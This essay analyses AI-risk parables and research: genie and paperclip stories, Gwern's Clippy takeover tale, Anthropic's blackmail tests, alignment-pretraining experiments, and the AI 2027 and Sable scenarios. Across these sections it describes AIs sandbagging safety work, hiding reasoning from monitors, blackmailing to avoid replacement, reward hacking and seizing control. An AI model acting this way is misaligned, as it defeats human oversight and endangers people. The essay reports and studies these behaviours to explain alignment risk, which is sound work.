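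In the invented example, you could use the pump more safely by asking only for your mother to be outside, with no bonus for distance. The firefighter is a hundred times likelier than the explosion to begin with, and a yes-or-no request doesn't change those odds, so he would come about 99 times out of 100. The explosion becomes the likelier outcome only because the score keeps rising with distance. The parable is therefore partly about badly chosen goals and partly about pushing a goal to its extreme.

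### The paperclip maximiser

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described a more famous machine four years earlier, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He argues that a superintelligence, a mind far better than the best human brains in practically every field, needn't have humanlike motives. Its only goal could be to make as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, he imagines a well-meaning team of programmers making a big mistake in designing a goal system. The resulting machine turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

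In Bostrom's paper, nobody asks for paperclips. He calls the goal "completely arbitrary" and doesn't say what the programmers got wrong. But people often retell the example as the story of an order taken too far. In *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (2026), an essay on AI agents, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan describe a machine "told to maximize paper-clip production". The retelling has some basis, because Bostrom also warns readers to be careful what they wish for from a superintelligence, since they might get it.

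Bostrom argues that the machine would resist correction because it judges every option by its current goal. A machine that expects to make a billion paperclips if left alone, and none if the programmers give it a kinder goal, would therefore oppose the change. It would also be better than people at planning and technology, and might persuade its keepers to let it out of confinement.

Bostrom found some comfort in this argument, because a machine with a friendly goal would protect that goal for the same reason. He therefore recommended giving a superintelligence an explicit goal structure with one clearly identified top goal.

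### A written goal and a planner

Behind these parables is a simple model of an agent with two parts. The goal is a rule that gives every possible outcome s a number U(s), called its utility. The planner considers each available plan a, estimates the probability P(s | a) that the plan will lead to each outcome, and chooses the plan with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = the sum, over all outcomes s, of P(s | a) × U(s)

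If U counts only paperclips, forests and people affect a plan's score only by changing the number of paperclips. A plan that destroys a city to make one extra paperclip scores higher than one that spares it. A better planner makes this worse because it finds more plans, including ones its designers would never have considered. The Outcome Pump is a looser version, since it makes high scores likely without always picking the highest.

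This model doesn't come from any one way of building AI. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave expected utility its modern foundation in 1944, in a book on economics and games. Bostrom left open whether a superintelligence would run on a computer or on cultured brain tissue. Wiener expected learning machines to be literal-minded too, because people would still define what counted as winning. But the parables, like symbolic AI and Asimov's laws, assume that people can write down a machine's goal and that the machine will then pursue it.

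In a 1984 afterword to Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names*, Marvin Minsky argued that "our goals themselves are ambiguous", though people like to imagine that they know what they want and merely can't express it.

A scene in the web novel *Soul Bound* illustrates his point. A singer named Kafana asks a genie for a tasty sausage, and the sausage arrives through her head. She gets round this genie by telling it to read her mind and do what she would approve of. The next genie is stronger and does its best to help. She asks it to give everybody a meaningful life full of fun, and it sends humanity out across the stars, wiping out alien species to make room for more orchestras. Her friend explains that Kafana has never worked out what she thinks about aliens.

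### The golem genie

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm of MIRI turned the wish story into a test of moral philosophy. They imagine an unstoppable genie that will return in fifty years and demand a set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe for ever. They give this "Golem Genie" two properties. "Superpower" means that it achieves its goals by methods nobody expects, and "literalness" means that it recognises only precise specifications and has no common sense.

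Muehlhauser and Helm consider what a machine of this kind would do if it followed various moral theories. If its goal were to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with tiny minds that repeat one blissful experience. A machine told to minimise human suffering could kill everyone painlessly. One told to satisfy people's desires might rewire their brains so that they want nothing except to lie quietly on the ground. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that nobody has yet found a theory that would be safe to give such a machine. They would prefer it to aim at what people would want under better conditions, such as knowing more.

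In a footnote, they explain that they mean a future machine whose utility function values states of the world, not the reinforcement-learning agents of their day, which learned by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. They set learning systems aside in the same year that a deep network won the image-recognition contest.

The golem in the name draws on both folklore and modern fantasy. Muehlhauser and Helm cite a study by Moshe Idel for the claim that some golems in Jewish folklore do exactly as told. Their only concrete example is a golem that polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper, for which they cite Terry Pratchett. The golems in his comic fantasy *Feet of Clay* (1996) keep working at a task until somebody tells them to stop.

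According to Brian Lancaster, a writer on Jewish mysticism whom Musa Giuliano cites, the golem was neither a servant nor a danger in the early legends. Changing attitudes to science later introduced both ideas. In one of Yudl Rosenberg's tales of the golem of Prague, published in 1909, the golem floods a house because nobody has told it to stop fetching water. But Goethe had used that plot in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" more than a century earlier.

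The literal-minded golem therefore seems to be a fairly modern character, and Pratchett may have done more than folklore to make it familiar to AI writers. He can't be the only source, since in 1964 Wiener had already grouped the golem with stories about wishes.

### When nobody can install the goal

In March 2023 a fiction writer using the name Bard asked for short stories that would explain the risks of AI. In *AI Fables* (2023), Bard wrote that tales of djinn and golems already illustrate "outer misalignment" (roughly, misspecification). Bard wanted a fable for "inner misalignment" (roughly, misgeneralisation), where training leaves the machine with a goal its designers didn't intend.

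The burning building can also illustrate misgeneralisation. Suppose engineers train a rescue robot in thousands of simulated fires. Having learned from the Outcome Pump, they give the robot a point only for a person who is alive, unhurt and outside. But all the simulated fires are on upper floors, so the way out is always down.

| Aim the robot might acquire | Score in training (upper floors) | Score in a real basement fire |
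|---|---|---|
| Get people out of the building | 1 | 1 |
| Take people downstairs | 1 | 0 |

Both aims earn full marks in training, so the engineers can't tell from the scores which one the robot has learned. If it has learned the second, it will take people in a burning basement flat further down, to the boiler room. Rewording the goal wouldn't help, because the engineers' goal was right. They needed to train the robot on fires where the two aims would lead it to act differently.

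In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues produced a real case with a simple video game called CoinRun. They trained a network on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they moved the coin, the network often ran past it to the end of the level.

A commenter on *AI Fables* had written "neutral-genie stories", in which the AI does what you asked but not what you wanted, but now advised writers to avoid them. The commenter argued that such stories belonged to the time before deep learning took over, when it seemed possible that people would control an AI's preferences. Nobody now knows how to give a superintelligence particular wants that will last as it becomes smarter, so in the commenter's view the stories describe a situation people cannot reach. The takeover scenarios of 2025 start from this inability to control what an AI wants.

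Another commenter disagreed, saying the stories still show why it matters to get a wish right, because deep learning might never lead to human-level AI, and if it did, engineers might still find a way to give it particular goals. This seems right. If engineers learned to install a goal reliably, a badly chosen one would become more dangerous, because the machine would actually pursue it. But the reply doesn't answer the complaint that the neutral genie skips the part nobody knows how to do, which is installing the goal.

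The same commenter recommended a story told by Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force. A drone earns points for destroying missile sites, but its human operator sometimes forbids a strike, so it kills the operator. After losing points for that, it destroys the tower the operator uses to communicate with it. News reports presented this as a real simulation until Hamilton explained it was a thought experiment. Hamilton talks about training the drone, but it pursues exactly what its points reward. A drone programmed with a written list of points would do the same, so this is a literal-genie story even though its vocabulary comes from machine learning.

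Another writer abandoned the genie story for nearly the opposite reason. In *Friendship is Optimal* (2012), an online novel by the pseudonymous Iceman, an AI that must satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies" moves humanity into a My Little Pony game. In *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), Iceman no longer considers the novel realistic, because making AI do what people want seems much easier than the theorists expected. Iceman and the commenter agree that deep learning has made the old stories out of date, but they disagree about whether this is good news.

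### Genies that book gym classes

Raghavan and Schneier (2026) think genie stories describe the AI agents people use now. Their *AIs as Modern Genies*, published that September, begins with three incidents from the same year. An agent doing routine work for a company ran into a problem and deleted the company's database and all its backups. An unreleased OpenAI model taking a hacking test escaped its isolated environment and broke into another company's systems. A third agent got somebody into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations.

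The gym booking fits the literal genie best. The user wanted a place in the class and got one, but hadn't thought to rule out cancelling strangers' bookings. The deleted database may only have been a blunder, and Schneier and Raghavan don't count plain errors as genie behaviour. They say the OpenAI model was trying to steal the test answers. But METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

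In July, Schneier and Raghavan had proposed measuring such behaviour with a "Genie coefficient", a pun on the Gini coefficient of inequality. They distinguish a "Dionysus genie", which misreads the request and buys a coffee plantation when you ask for coffee, from a "golem genie", which gets you what you meant but does damage along the way. They would test agents in sealed copies of real systems, with tempting shortcuts in them, and weight each failure by the harm it would do. The test would also have to penalise refusals and endless questions, or an agent could get a perfect score by doing nothing.

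The commenter who gave up neutral-genie stories was talking about the lasting preferences of a machine much smarter than people, and these incidents don't refute that view. The gym agent was a trained system for which nobody wrote a utility function, and the user's request served as its goal for one task. A trained agent can behave like a genie when handling a gym booking even though its makers still have no way to choose what a superintelligence would want.

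### Failing to understand and failing to care

Raghavan and Schneier also argue that AI can't yet grasp the unstated context that makes a request sensible. That seems inconsistent with how well language models handle ordinary requests. A current model can recognize without being told that blowing up a building is a bad way to rescue somebody from it. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk, notes that some people think this understanding makes wish-style failures less likely, while others disagree. The gym agent's model could probably have explained why cancelling strangers' bookings is wrong, but an agent can have that knowledge and still not act on it.

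The same distinction underlies a dispute about what Yudkowsky meant in 2007. In October 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI's writers had treated it as very hard to specify human values in a form a machine could use. He said GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad about as well as people can, so that part of the problem looked much easier than the writers had claimed.

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of his essay, complaining that people were misrepresenting it as a claim that a superintelligence would find human values hard to understand or predict. He wrote that the example wasn't about an AI and that his point was how much information it takes to describe human values. The amount matters because somebody has to put all of that information into the machine's goals.

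Yudkowsky's essay mostly supports him. The pump has no mind, so it can't misunderstand anybody, and he ends by asking for a genie that shares your values, not one that is better at guessing them. Other early writers also expected machines to understand. Bostrom suggested asking a superintelligence to help work out "the real intention of our request", and a 2013 post on LessWrong, the forum where the essay appears, was titled "The genie knows, but doesn't care".

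His remark that the example isn't about AI is less convincing, because he calls the pump a genie and sorts genies partly by their intelligence. The next day, in his essay "Lost Purposes", he wrote about people who "wish to the genie of an imagined AI" and linked to the parable. Readers who came away expecting machines to miss the point of a request could also have got the idea from Muehlhauser and Helm, who define their genie as literal.

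Even if Yudkowsky is right about what he meant, language models may weaken the parable. His user has to describe a whole morality to the pump. A user today could have the pump reset any future that a language model classifies as bad. This would rule out the explosion, the fall from the window and many disasters the user had never thought of.

But the pump would then favour any future the model rates highly, even by mistake. It would keep futures in which your mother is safe, but also futures in which she only looks safe to the model, or in which something has damaged the model so that it rates everything highly. The Regret Button failed in the same way. This problem gets worse the harder the machine searches. A machine that considers a few ordinary rescues will seldom find a future that the model wrongly rates highly, but one that searches every possible future for the highest score very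 probably will.

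## Gwern's "Clippy" story: a model that learns from stories about AI

By 2022, people had written about Bostrom's paperclip maximiser so often online that it appeared in language models' training text. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen (2022) based the plot of *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* on this. In the story, a model in training comes across a web page about an evil AI called Clippy and begins to suspect that the page is about itself. Clippy was also the nickname of the cartoon paperclip that offered unwanted help to users of Microsoft Office.

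### An ordinary training run

A reviewer wants a researcher at a company called MoogleBook to add error bars to a paper. The researcher starts another run of HQU, a program that searches for better ways to learn, and goes out in San Francisco. The run will take about a day. It is too small to fall under an international agreement that requires a month's notice and an ethics board's approval for larger runs.

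HQU starts as evolutionary computation. It breeds random scraps of code, keeps those that earn the most reward in simulated games, and so rediscovers neural networks and how to train them. Its tasks grow to include predicting text, writing programs and using live websites. Then one change works much better than usual. Gwern suggests several possible reasons, including luck, without choosing between them. The improvement makes only a small bump in the graphs, which nobody is watching at three in the morning.

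HQU now has a concept of itself as an agent in a world, and it realises that its reward comes from software it could tamper with. It is then given an old web page to predict, which contains a dialogue about Clippy, an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to turn on people. MoogleBook had censored the training text using a list of forbidden terms, but "paperclip" apparently wasn't on the list. To predict what Clippy will say next, HQU has to work out what Clippy wants. It notices that Clippy's situation matches its own, and assigns a probability of perhaps 0.001% to the idea that it is Clippy.

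Later HQU plays the part through to the end, where Clippy seizes the computers and sets its own reward as high as it can. The imagined reward is so large that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything HQU has earned so far. HQU begins to favour actions that Clippy would take, and then treats those actions as evidence that it is Clippy. The rule for updating odds on new evidence is

new odds = old odds × P(action | Clippy) / P(action | not Clippy)

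Gwern doesn't give probabilities for the actions, so this example assumes that each is ten times as likely if HQU is Clippy. The odds that it is Clippy start at about 1 to 100,000. After two such actions they are 1 to 1,000, or roughly 0.1%, which is the next figure Gwern gives. Three more actions would make the odds even.

This reasoning is circular. HQU chose the actions because it was already wondering whether it was Clippy, and any model wondering the same thing might have chosen them too, so they are poor evidence that it is Clippy. But HQU learned to reason by predicting text, and in most stories a character who has just acted like a villain goes on acting like one.

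HQU escapes through a badly built website, and from then on Gwern calls it Clippy. It steals money and computing power, copies itself around the world and wipes out humanity. Despite its name, it pursues reward rather than paperclips. A more powerful AI at a national laboratory raises the alarm, but it is slow because people audit every part of its work. Its managers run it again in case the alarm is false, and Clippy destroys it before the second run finishes.

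### What Gwern borrowed and what he invented

In his introduction, Gwern says he wanted to imagine a sudden takeover using only known kinds of neural network and known effects of scale. He also includes an annotated bibliography, which shows that he had the research of his day in mind.

| Step in the story | Research behind it | What Gwern adds |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution discovers how to learn | AutoML-Zero, a Google project that evolved simple learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations | A version that produces a general-purpose agent |
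| Abilities grow with scale | Measured improvements as developers use bigger networks and more data | A fairly small model that overtakes the largest ones through luck |
| A skill appears suddenly | "Grokking", in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training examples | The new skill is a concept of itself |
| The model plays characters | Language models continue a text in the style and quality of its opening | The model suspects that one character is its real identity |
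| The idea stays with the model | Experiments with networks that keep learning as they work | A reliable method that saves what the model learns in each session |

Readers on LessWrong argued about the research that *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* borrows. One reader who knew most of that research still couldn't work out how the parts of HQU fit together, or where in the program the evolutionary search took place.

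Another reader, LGS, objected to a link about MuZero, a program that plays Go and other games. Gwern cites it as an example of a network that learns to search through possible moves internally, but MuZero's designers built the search in as a separate step. The blogger nostalgebraist replied that MuZero's network is trained to predict the results of that search, so the network might learn to do some searching itself. LGS wanted to see a network beat people at Go with the separate search switched off.

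The plot depends most on the last two rows of the table, where Gwern goes furthest beyond the research. Without them, HQU could write a convincing speech for Clippy and then continue to the next web page, never acting as Clippy itself.

### Why Clippy has to learn from text

A programmer could store the Clippy dialogue in a hand-coded symbolic AI system, which could then answer questions about it. The system's goals would be in another part of the program, so the stored dialogue wouldn't change them or make the system imitate the villain unless somebody had written a rule to that effect. HAL would have faced the same two conflicting orders even with every novel about murderous computers in its memory.

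Language models have no such division between facts and conduct. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, developers adjust a single set of weights to predict the next word of the training text. To predict text about a villain well, the model has to learn something about how villains behave, and it uses the same weights to write its own replies.

Suppose computers resist being shut down in seven out of ten relevant stories in the training text. A model that has learned this pattern will write about resistance roughly seven times in ten when given the opening of a similar story. An instruction such as "You are an AI", followed by an email about a shutdown, looks very much like such an opening. Developers use a second stage of training, called post-training, to teach the model to respond as a helpful assistant instead.

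The rest of Gwern's plot doesn't require HQU to learn from human writing. An agent trained only on games could also discover that it gets more reward by seizing control of the reward. Whether the plan would work doesn't depend on whether the agent is Clippy. In the story, HQU gets the idea, and a reason to take it seriously, from human writing. Without that writing, the story would be a more familiar one about reward hacking.

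### Self-fulfilling misalignment

In his 2025 essay *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind who posts as TurnTrout, argued that something similar might be happening to real models. He worried that a model trained on text predicting that AI will deceive people and resist control might learn to do so.

In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner said that the bad behaviour researchers find in models often matches earlier predictions suspiciously closely. He acknowledged that the predictions may have been right, or that researchers may find only what they look for. He called the hypothesis "pretty hypothetical" but thought the mechanism was probably real.

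Transformer describes an experiment that shows the mechanism in a harmless form. Researchers trained a model on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

A case from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is closer to Gwern's story. Its report on Claude 4 describes a model that sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI during training. The persona came from Anthropic's own research on AI deception, and the company thought the model had probably picked it up from transcripts the researchers had published. Those transcripts recorded experiments, so the harmful text wasn't science fiction.

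In June 2025, nostalgebraist's *the void* made a broader argument about where an AI assistant's character comes from. Developers gave the assistant only a sketchy description, so a model has to fill in the rest, partly from what people say about AI. On this view, researchers who keep writing about treacherous assistants and placing models in dramas about treachery may be helping to create the character they fear.

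Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, agreed with much of the essay but not with this part. In a reply to nostalgebraist, he imagined a model with only two possible characters, one good and one bad. More writing about misalignment might shift the balance between them by "a couple bits", where each bit doubles the odds. Post-training would then shift it much further the other way.

The following example uses invented figures. The two characters start out equally likely, and the extra writing shifts the odds towards the bad one by two bits.

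| Strength of post-training | Chance of the bad character, no extra writing | Chance of the bad character, with extra writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 80% |
| 1 bit towards the good character | 33% | 67% |
| 10 bits towards the good character | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Strong post-training makes the extra writing almost irrelevant, as Hubinger said. But the writing still makes a large difference in situations that post-training hardly covers.

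### Anthropic's blackmail tests

Anthropic had already found a situation of this kind in a 2025 test, which placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company and gave it access to emails showing that the engineer responsible for replacing the model was having an affair. In some versions of the test, Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

In May 2026, Anthropic attributed the blackmail to online writing that shows AI as "evil and interested in self-preservation", in a post on X quoted by Euronews (2026). The company added that its later models never blackmailed anyone in the test.

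In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give a more cautious technical account. They considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or whether lessons from other tasks had carried over badly, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety examples were conversations, whereas the blackmail test let the model act by sending emails. They think that Claude, with little training for such a case, treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They say it had "most likely" learned from science fiction how AIs behave in such situations.

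One experiment supports the idea that Claude was falling back on another character. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to sabotage cancer research and varied the name of the AI in the scenario. The model misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, but it behaved worse under randomly chosen names, which suggests that post-training may have tied good conduct to the Claude character in particular.

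The team also tried to change the model's expectations by training it on fiction about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. A language model wrote the stories, and the team trained a model on about 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of them, followed by ordinary conversations. The stories weren't about blackmail, but the model misbehaved significantly less than one trained without them. Training on a larger collection that also included documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In further experiments with smaller models, those trained on constitutional documents continued to behave better than the others throughout later reinforcement learning.

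These results show that stories can improve a model's behaviour, but not that stories caused the original problem. The team also brought misbehaviour close to zero without fiction, by training Claude on conversations in which it advised users about ethical dilemmas. A more direct test would be to remove the writing about AI from the training text and train a new model from scratch.

### Training with and without text about AI

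In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. These models are small by current standards, but each still took about 20,000 hours of processor time to train. The researchers trained them on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality material.

They trained four versions, the first on ordinary text. For the second, they used a list of terms to filter out most discussion of AI, including stories about villains such as HAL, which removed about 9% of the web documents. The other two used the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AIs facing difficult decisions. One version's documents showed the AIs behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well. Both sets ranged from research papers and news articles to science fiction and film plots.

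The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions with two possible answers, one of them harmful. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make that successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions based on articles and textbook chapters on AI safety. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions.

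| Training text | Harmful answers, article questions | Harmful answers, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing the discussion of AI made the models choose fewer harmful answers, which is the most direct evidence so far for Turner's hypothesis. The filter also removed news and research, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect came from fiction. Adding documents about good behaviour had a much larger effect, which carried over to the textbook questions.

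The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Random guessing would give the harmful answer half the time, so 51% is hard to distinguish from chance. The extra bad examples also made no difference on the textbook questions.

Part of the effect remained after post-training. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training and, in one set of tests, a prompt asking them to be helpful, harmless and honest. With that prompt, the model trained on ordinary text chose harmful answers to 34% of the article questions, and the model trained with extra good examples did so for 9%. The gap was 25 percentage points, down from 36 before post-training, though the comparison is rough because the prompt also changed.

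The model trained on extra bad examples ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. This result doesn't fit well with the idea that villainous AIs in the training text produce villainous models. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that is already familiar with it. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted through post-training.

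Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too small for realistic tests in which an AI uses tools over a long task. A model that chooses a harmful action in answer to a written question might be unable to carry it out, or might behave differently if it could. They also couldn't afford to train each version several times, so some differences could be due to chance. Larger models might respond differently, and companies now use much more post-training.

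### Playing a villain and wanting what a villain wants

Some of the blackmail has simpler explanations. Fortune (2025) points out that Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model two real options, accepting its replacement or attempting blackmail. A test like this can show that a model is capable of choosing blackmail, but not how often it would do so if it had better options.

A model could also arrive at blackmail by planning. In one example from Kutasov and colleagues, a model whose goal is to serve American interests reasons that it could not do so once decommissioned, and decides to use what it knows about the affair. HAL could have reasoned the same way, and Bostrom's argument about goals predicts this behavior. A science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article said that AIs misbehave in fiction for the same reason they might in reality, because it serves their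 goals. It is hard to tell whether a model is planning or imitating fiction, since one that had learned this reasoning from novels would write much the same thing.

The Next Web (2026) offers a more reassuring interpretation of Anthropic's statement, which is that a model predicting the next words of a story about a cornered AI needn't have goals of its own. If the model is only playing a part, it should behave differently once someone changes the scene, just as an actor stops being Macbeth when the play ends. The experiment with names fits this view, because the model's behaviour changed with the character.

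In the earlier blackmail study, Anthropic found that Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. We would more naturally expect the opposite if Claude had been knowingly acting in fiction. But characters in a story usually believe their situation is real, so a model that wrote "this is real" could still have been playing one. Claude may also have behaved better when it stated that it was in a test because it expected someone to be checking.

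Gwern had already mocked the reassuring view. Partway through the takeover, he assures the reader that Clippy only "fake-plans" and "fake-learns", then adds in brackets that the deaths are real. He is right that it makes no difference to a victim whether the killer was only playing a part. For developers trying to prevent the next attack, though, it matters whether the behaviour belongs to one role or would continue in any role.

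HQU keeps its role in every later session because its training saves the idea that it is Clippy. Most released models have fixed weights, so a role taken up in one conversation doesn't automatically carry over to the next. The role can reappear in a later model if people publish the conversation and developers train that model on it, which is roughly what Anthropic thinks happened with the deceptive persona in one of its models.

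### Stories written for models

If bad stories can harm a model, one response is to write good ones. The most popular comment under Gwern's story on LessWrong is a joke along these lines by Iceman, who wrote the novel *Friendship is Optimal*. He writes, in the tone of an encyclopaedia, that Clippy is much less likely to exist than CelestAI, the novel's pony-loving AI. He seems to be addressing any future model trained on the page.

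Others have since tried this seriously. Transformer reports a $5,000 grant to explore an "AI fiction publishing house" that would produce stories about benevolent AI. A group called Hyperstition supplied hundreds of thousands of such stories for some of Tice and colleagues' experiments.

Sam Marks, another researcher who replied to nostalgebraist, doubted that hopeful writing would help much. Developers sometimes reward bad behaviour by accident, for example when a model cheats on a programming task by writing code that passes the tests without doing what was asked. A model rewarded for cheating would learn from experience that cheating works, however many stories it had read about honest machines.

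## "AI 2027" and Sable: takeover by trained agents

Badly aimed rewards also cause the trouble in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the most widely discussed takeover story of 2025. *AI 2027* is scenario fiction, a forecast told as a story. It describes month by month how an American company might lose control of its AI models, and it has two endings. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, Eli Lifland is a forecaster, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it livelier. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

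Five months later, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book-length argument whose middle part is a story about an AI called Sable.

### From Agent-1 to Agent-4

OpenBrain, the fictional company in *AI 2027*, wants its models to be good at AI research above all, because faster research will keep it ahead of its American rivals and of DeepCent, the leading Chinese company. *AI 2027* measures the research speedup with a multiplier. When the multiplier is 1.5, OpenBrain improves its methods as much in one week as its staff would in a week and a half without AI.

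| Date in the story | Model | Research multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |

In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed. Research goes only four times faster, because programming is one part of it and experiments need chips. This multiplier excludes growth in computing power, which continues at its usual rate and which "AI 2027" estimates accounts for about half of ordinary progress. A multiplier of 10 in June therefore makes overall progress (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5 times faster, which "AI 2027" rounds to "about 5x".

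OpenBrain can't directly set its models' goals. It writes a "Spec", a document of goals and rules, and trains each model to follow it, but nobody can check whether a model has adopted the rules or only learned to appear to. Training first gives the model the character of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Long training on difficult tasks then weakens that character, because it rewards success more than honesty, and graders can detect dishonesty in only a few subjects.

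An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model's experiment fails. The model earns 2 points if it admits the failure. If it presents the failure as a success, it earns 10 points when the graders believe it and nothing when they don't. Lying therefore earns more on average whenever the graders catch fewer than 80% of false reports. If they catch 95% of false claims about code and 30% of those about research strategy, a lie earns an average of 0.5 points for code and 7 for strategy, so training would teach the model to be honest about code and to lie about strategy.

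Much more training of this kind produces Agent-4, which likes succeeding at tasks and advancing research, and treats everything else as an annoying constraint. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about fifty times human speed. A single copy doesn't mind being shut down, since that happens routinely in its work, but the copies as a group want to continue. They do most of what OpenBrain asks but hold back on the safety research that might expose them.

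OpenBrain's tests are shorter and simpler than Agent-4's daily work, so Agent-4 recognises them and behaves well. But when Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety tasks, as if they had been putting effort into doing them badly. Probes, which detect traces of particular ideas inside a network, also keep finding thoughts of deception and takeover. This evidence is inconclusive, and OpenBrain is only two months ahead of its rival DeepCent. After somebody leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, a committee of executives and officials must decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4.

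### Two votes of six to four

In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the Spec. Agent-5 wins over the government by giving excellent advice. It then persuades the US military that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI tells Beijing the same about America. The two AIs arrange a peace treaty under which both countries replace them with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the AIs. In 2030, Consensus-1 kills nearly all people with biological weapons because they are in the way of its factories.

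In the *AI 2027* slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and the plot depends on how the AI models reason. Language models of 2025 reason at length by writing text and reading it back. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits. Agent-3 and Agent-4 instead feed the network's internal numbers back into it, a method *AI 2027* calls "neuralese". Five thousand 16-bit numbers could hold 80,000 bits, nearly 5,000 times as much as a token, but people can't read them.

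OpenBrain locks the memory that the copies of Agent-4 share, so they must message each other in English. Researchers ask isolated copies the same questions, and the copies contradict one another, which gives OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English. It speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Its aims are no better, because its training is largely the same, but the researchers can now read its plans. They use it to find out which kinds of training produce the aims in the Spec, and a month or two later they have a model they can trust.

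### One night at Galvanic

Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, describes the Sable chapters as a science fiction story that Yudkowsky and Soares offer as one example of how disaster might happen. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the story begins when a company called Galvanic finishes training Sable, an advanced reasoning model. Sable has a more human-like long-term memory than earlier models, does most of its reasoning in something other than human language, and performs better the more machines it runs on at once.

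Galvanic runs Sable overnight on 200,000 chips to see whether it can solve famous mathematical problems. Training has left Sable with preferences that nobody intended, and it realises that it could satisfy them better if Galvanic didn't change it. It finds a way of thinking that gets past Galvanic's monitors, and arranges its thoughts so that the next round of training will strengthen the tendencies it wants to keep.

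Galvanic then sells Sable's services to other companies. Sable gets a copy of itself onto computers that Galvanic doesn't watch, collects money and recruits people to work for it. Later it spreads an engineered virus that causes cancer. The survivors need AI to search for treatments and robots to do the work of the sick, so they build more of the machines that Sable needs. Once it is far more intelligent than people, it no longer needs them, and they die as it takes over the planet's matter and energy.

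Galvanic takes some precautions. It has other AIs supervise Sable, and it uses honeypots, staged temptations meant to reveal whether a model will misbehave when it thinks it can. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, on the book's website, explains that without these precautions readers might attribute Sable's success to Yudkowsky and Soares's cynicism about AI companies. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* defends the company's mistakes as realistic but also admits that they made the story easier to write, because a more careful company would have lost control later, to a smarter AI whose moves would have been harder to invent.

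### What the plots take from current AI

| Step in the plot | *AI 2027* | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Aims emerge from training | Agent-4 comes to value success and research for their own sake | Sable has preferences that nobody intended |
| One model runs as many copies | 300,000 copies of Agent-4 act as a group | Copies work for many companies while one runs in secret |
| People can't read the reasoning | Neuralese replaces written text | Sable reasons mostly in a non-human form |
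| Behaviour changes under testing | Agent-4 recognises tests and passes them | Sable hides its plans from its monitors |
| AI speeds up AI research | The multiplier rises from 1.5 to 50 | Sable improves its own reasoning |

A machine running on written rules could do some of this. Any program can run in as many copies, and a symbolic AI could also help design a better AI. But if programmers had written Agent-4's goals, the safety team could have looked them up, and the committee would have had much less to argue about. Both plots depend on a machine whose makers don't know its goals, and people currently build such machines by training them.

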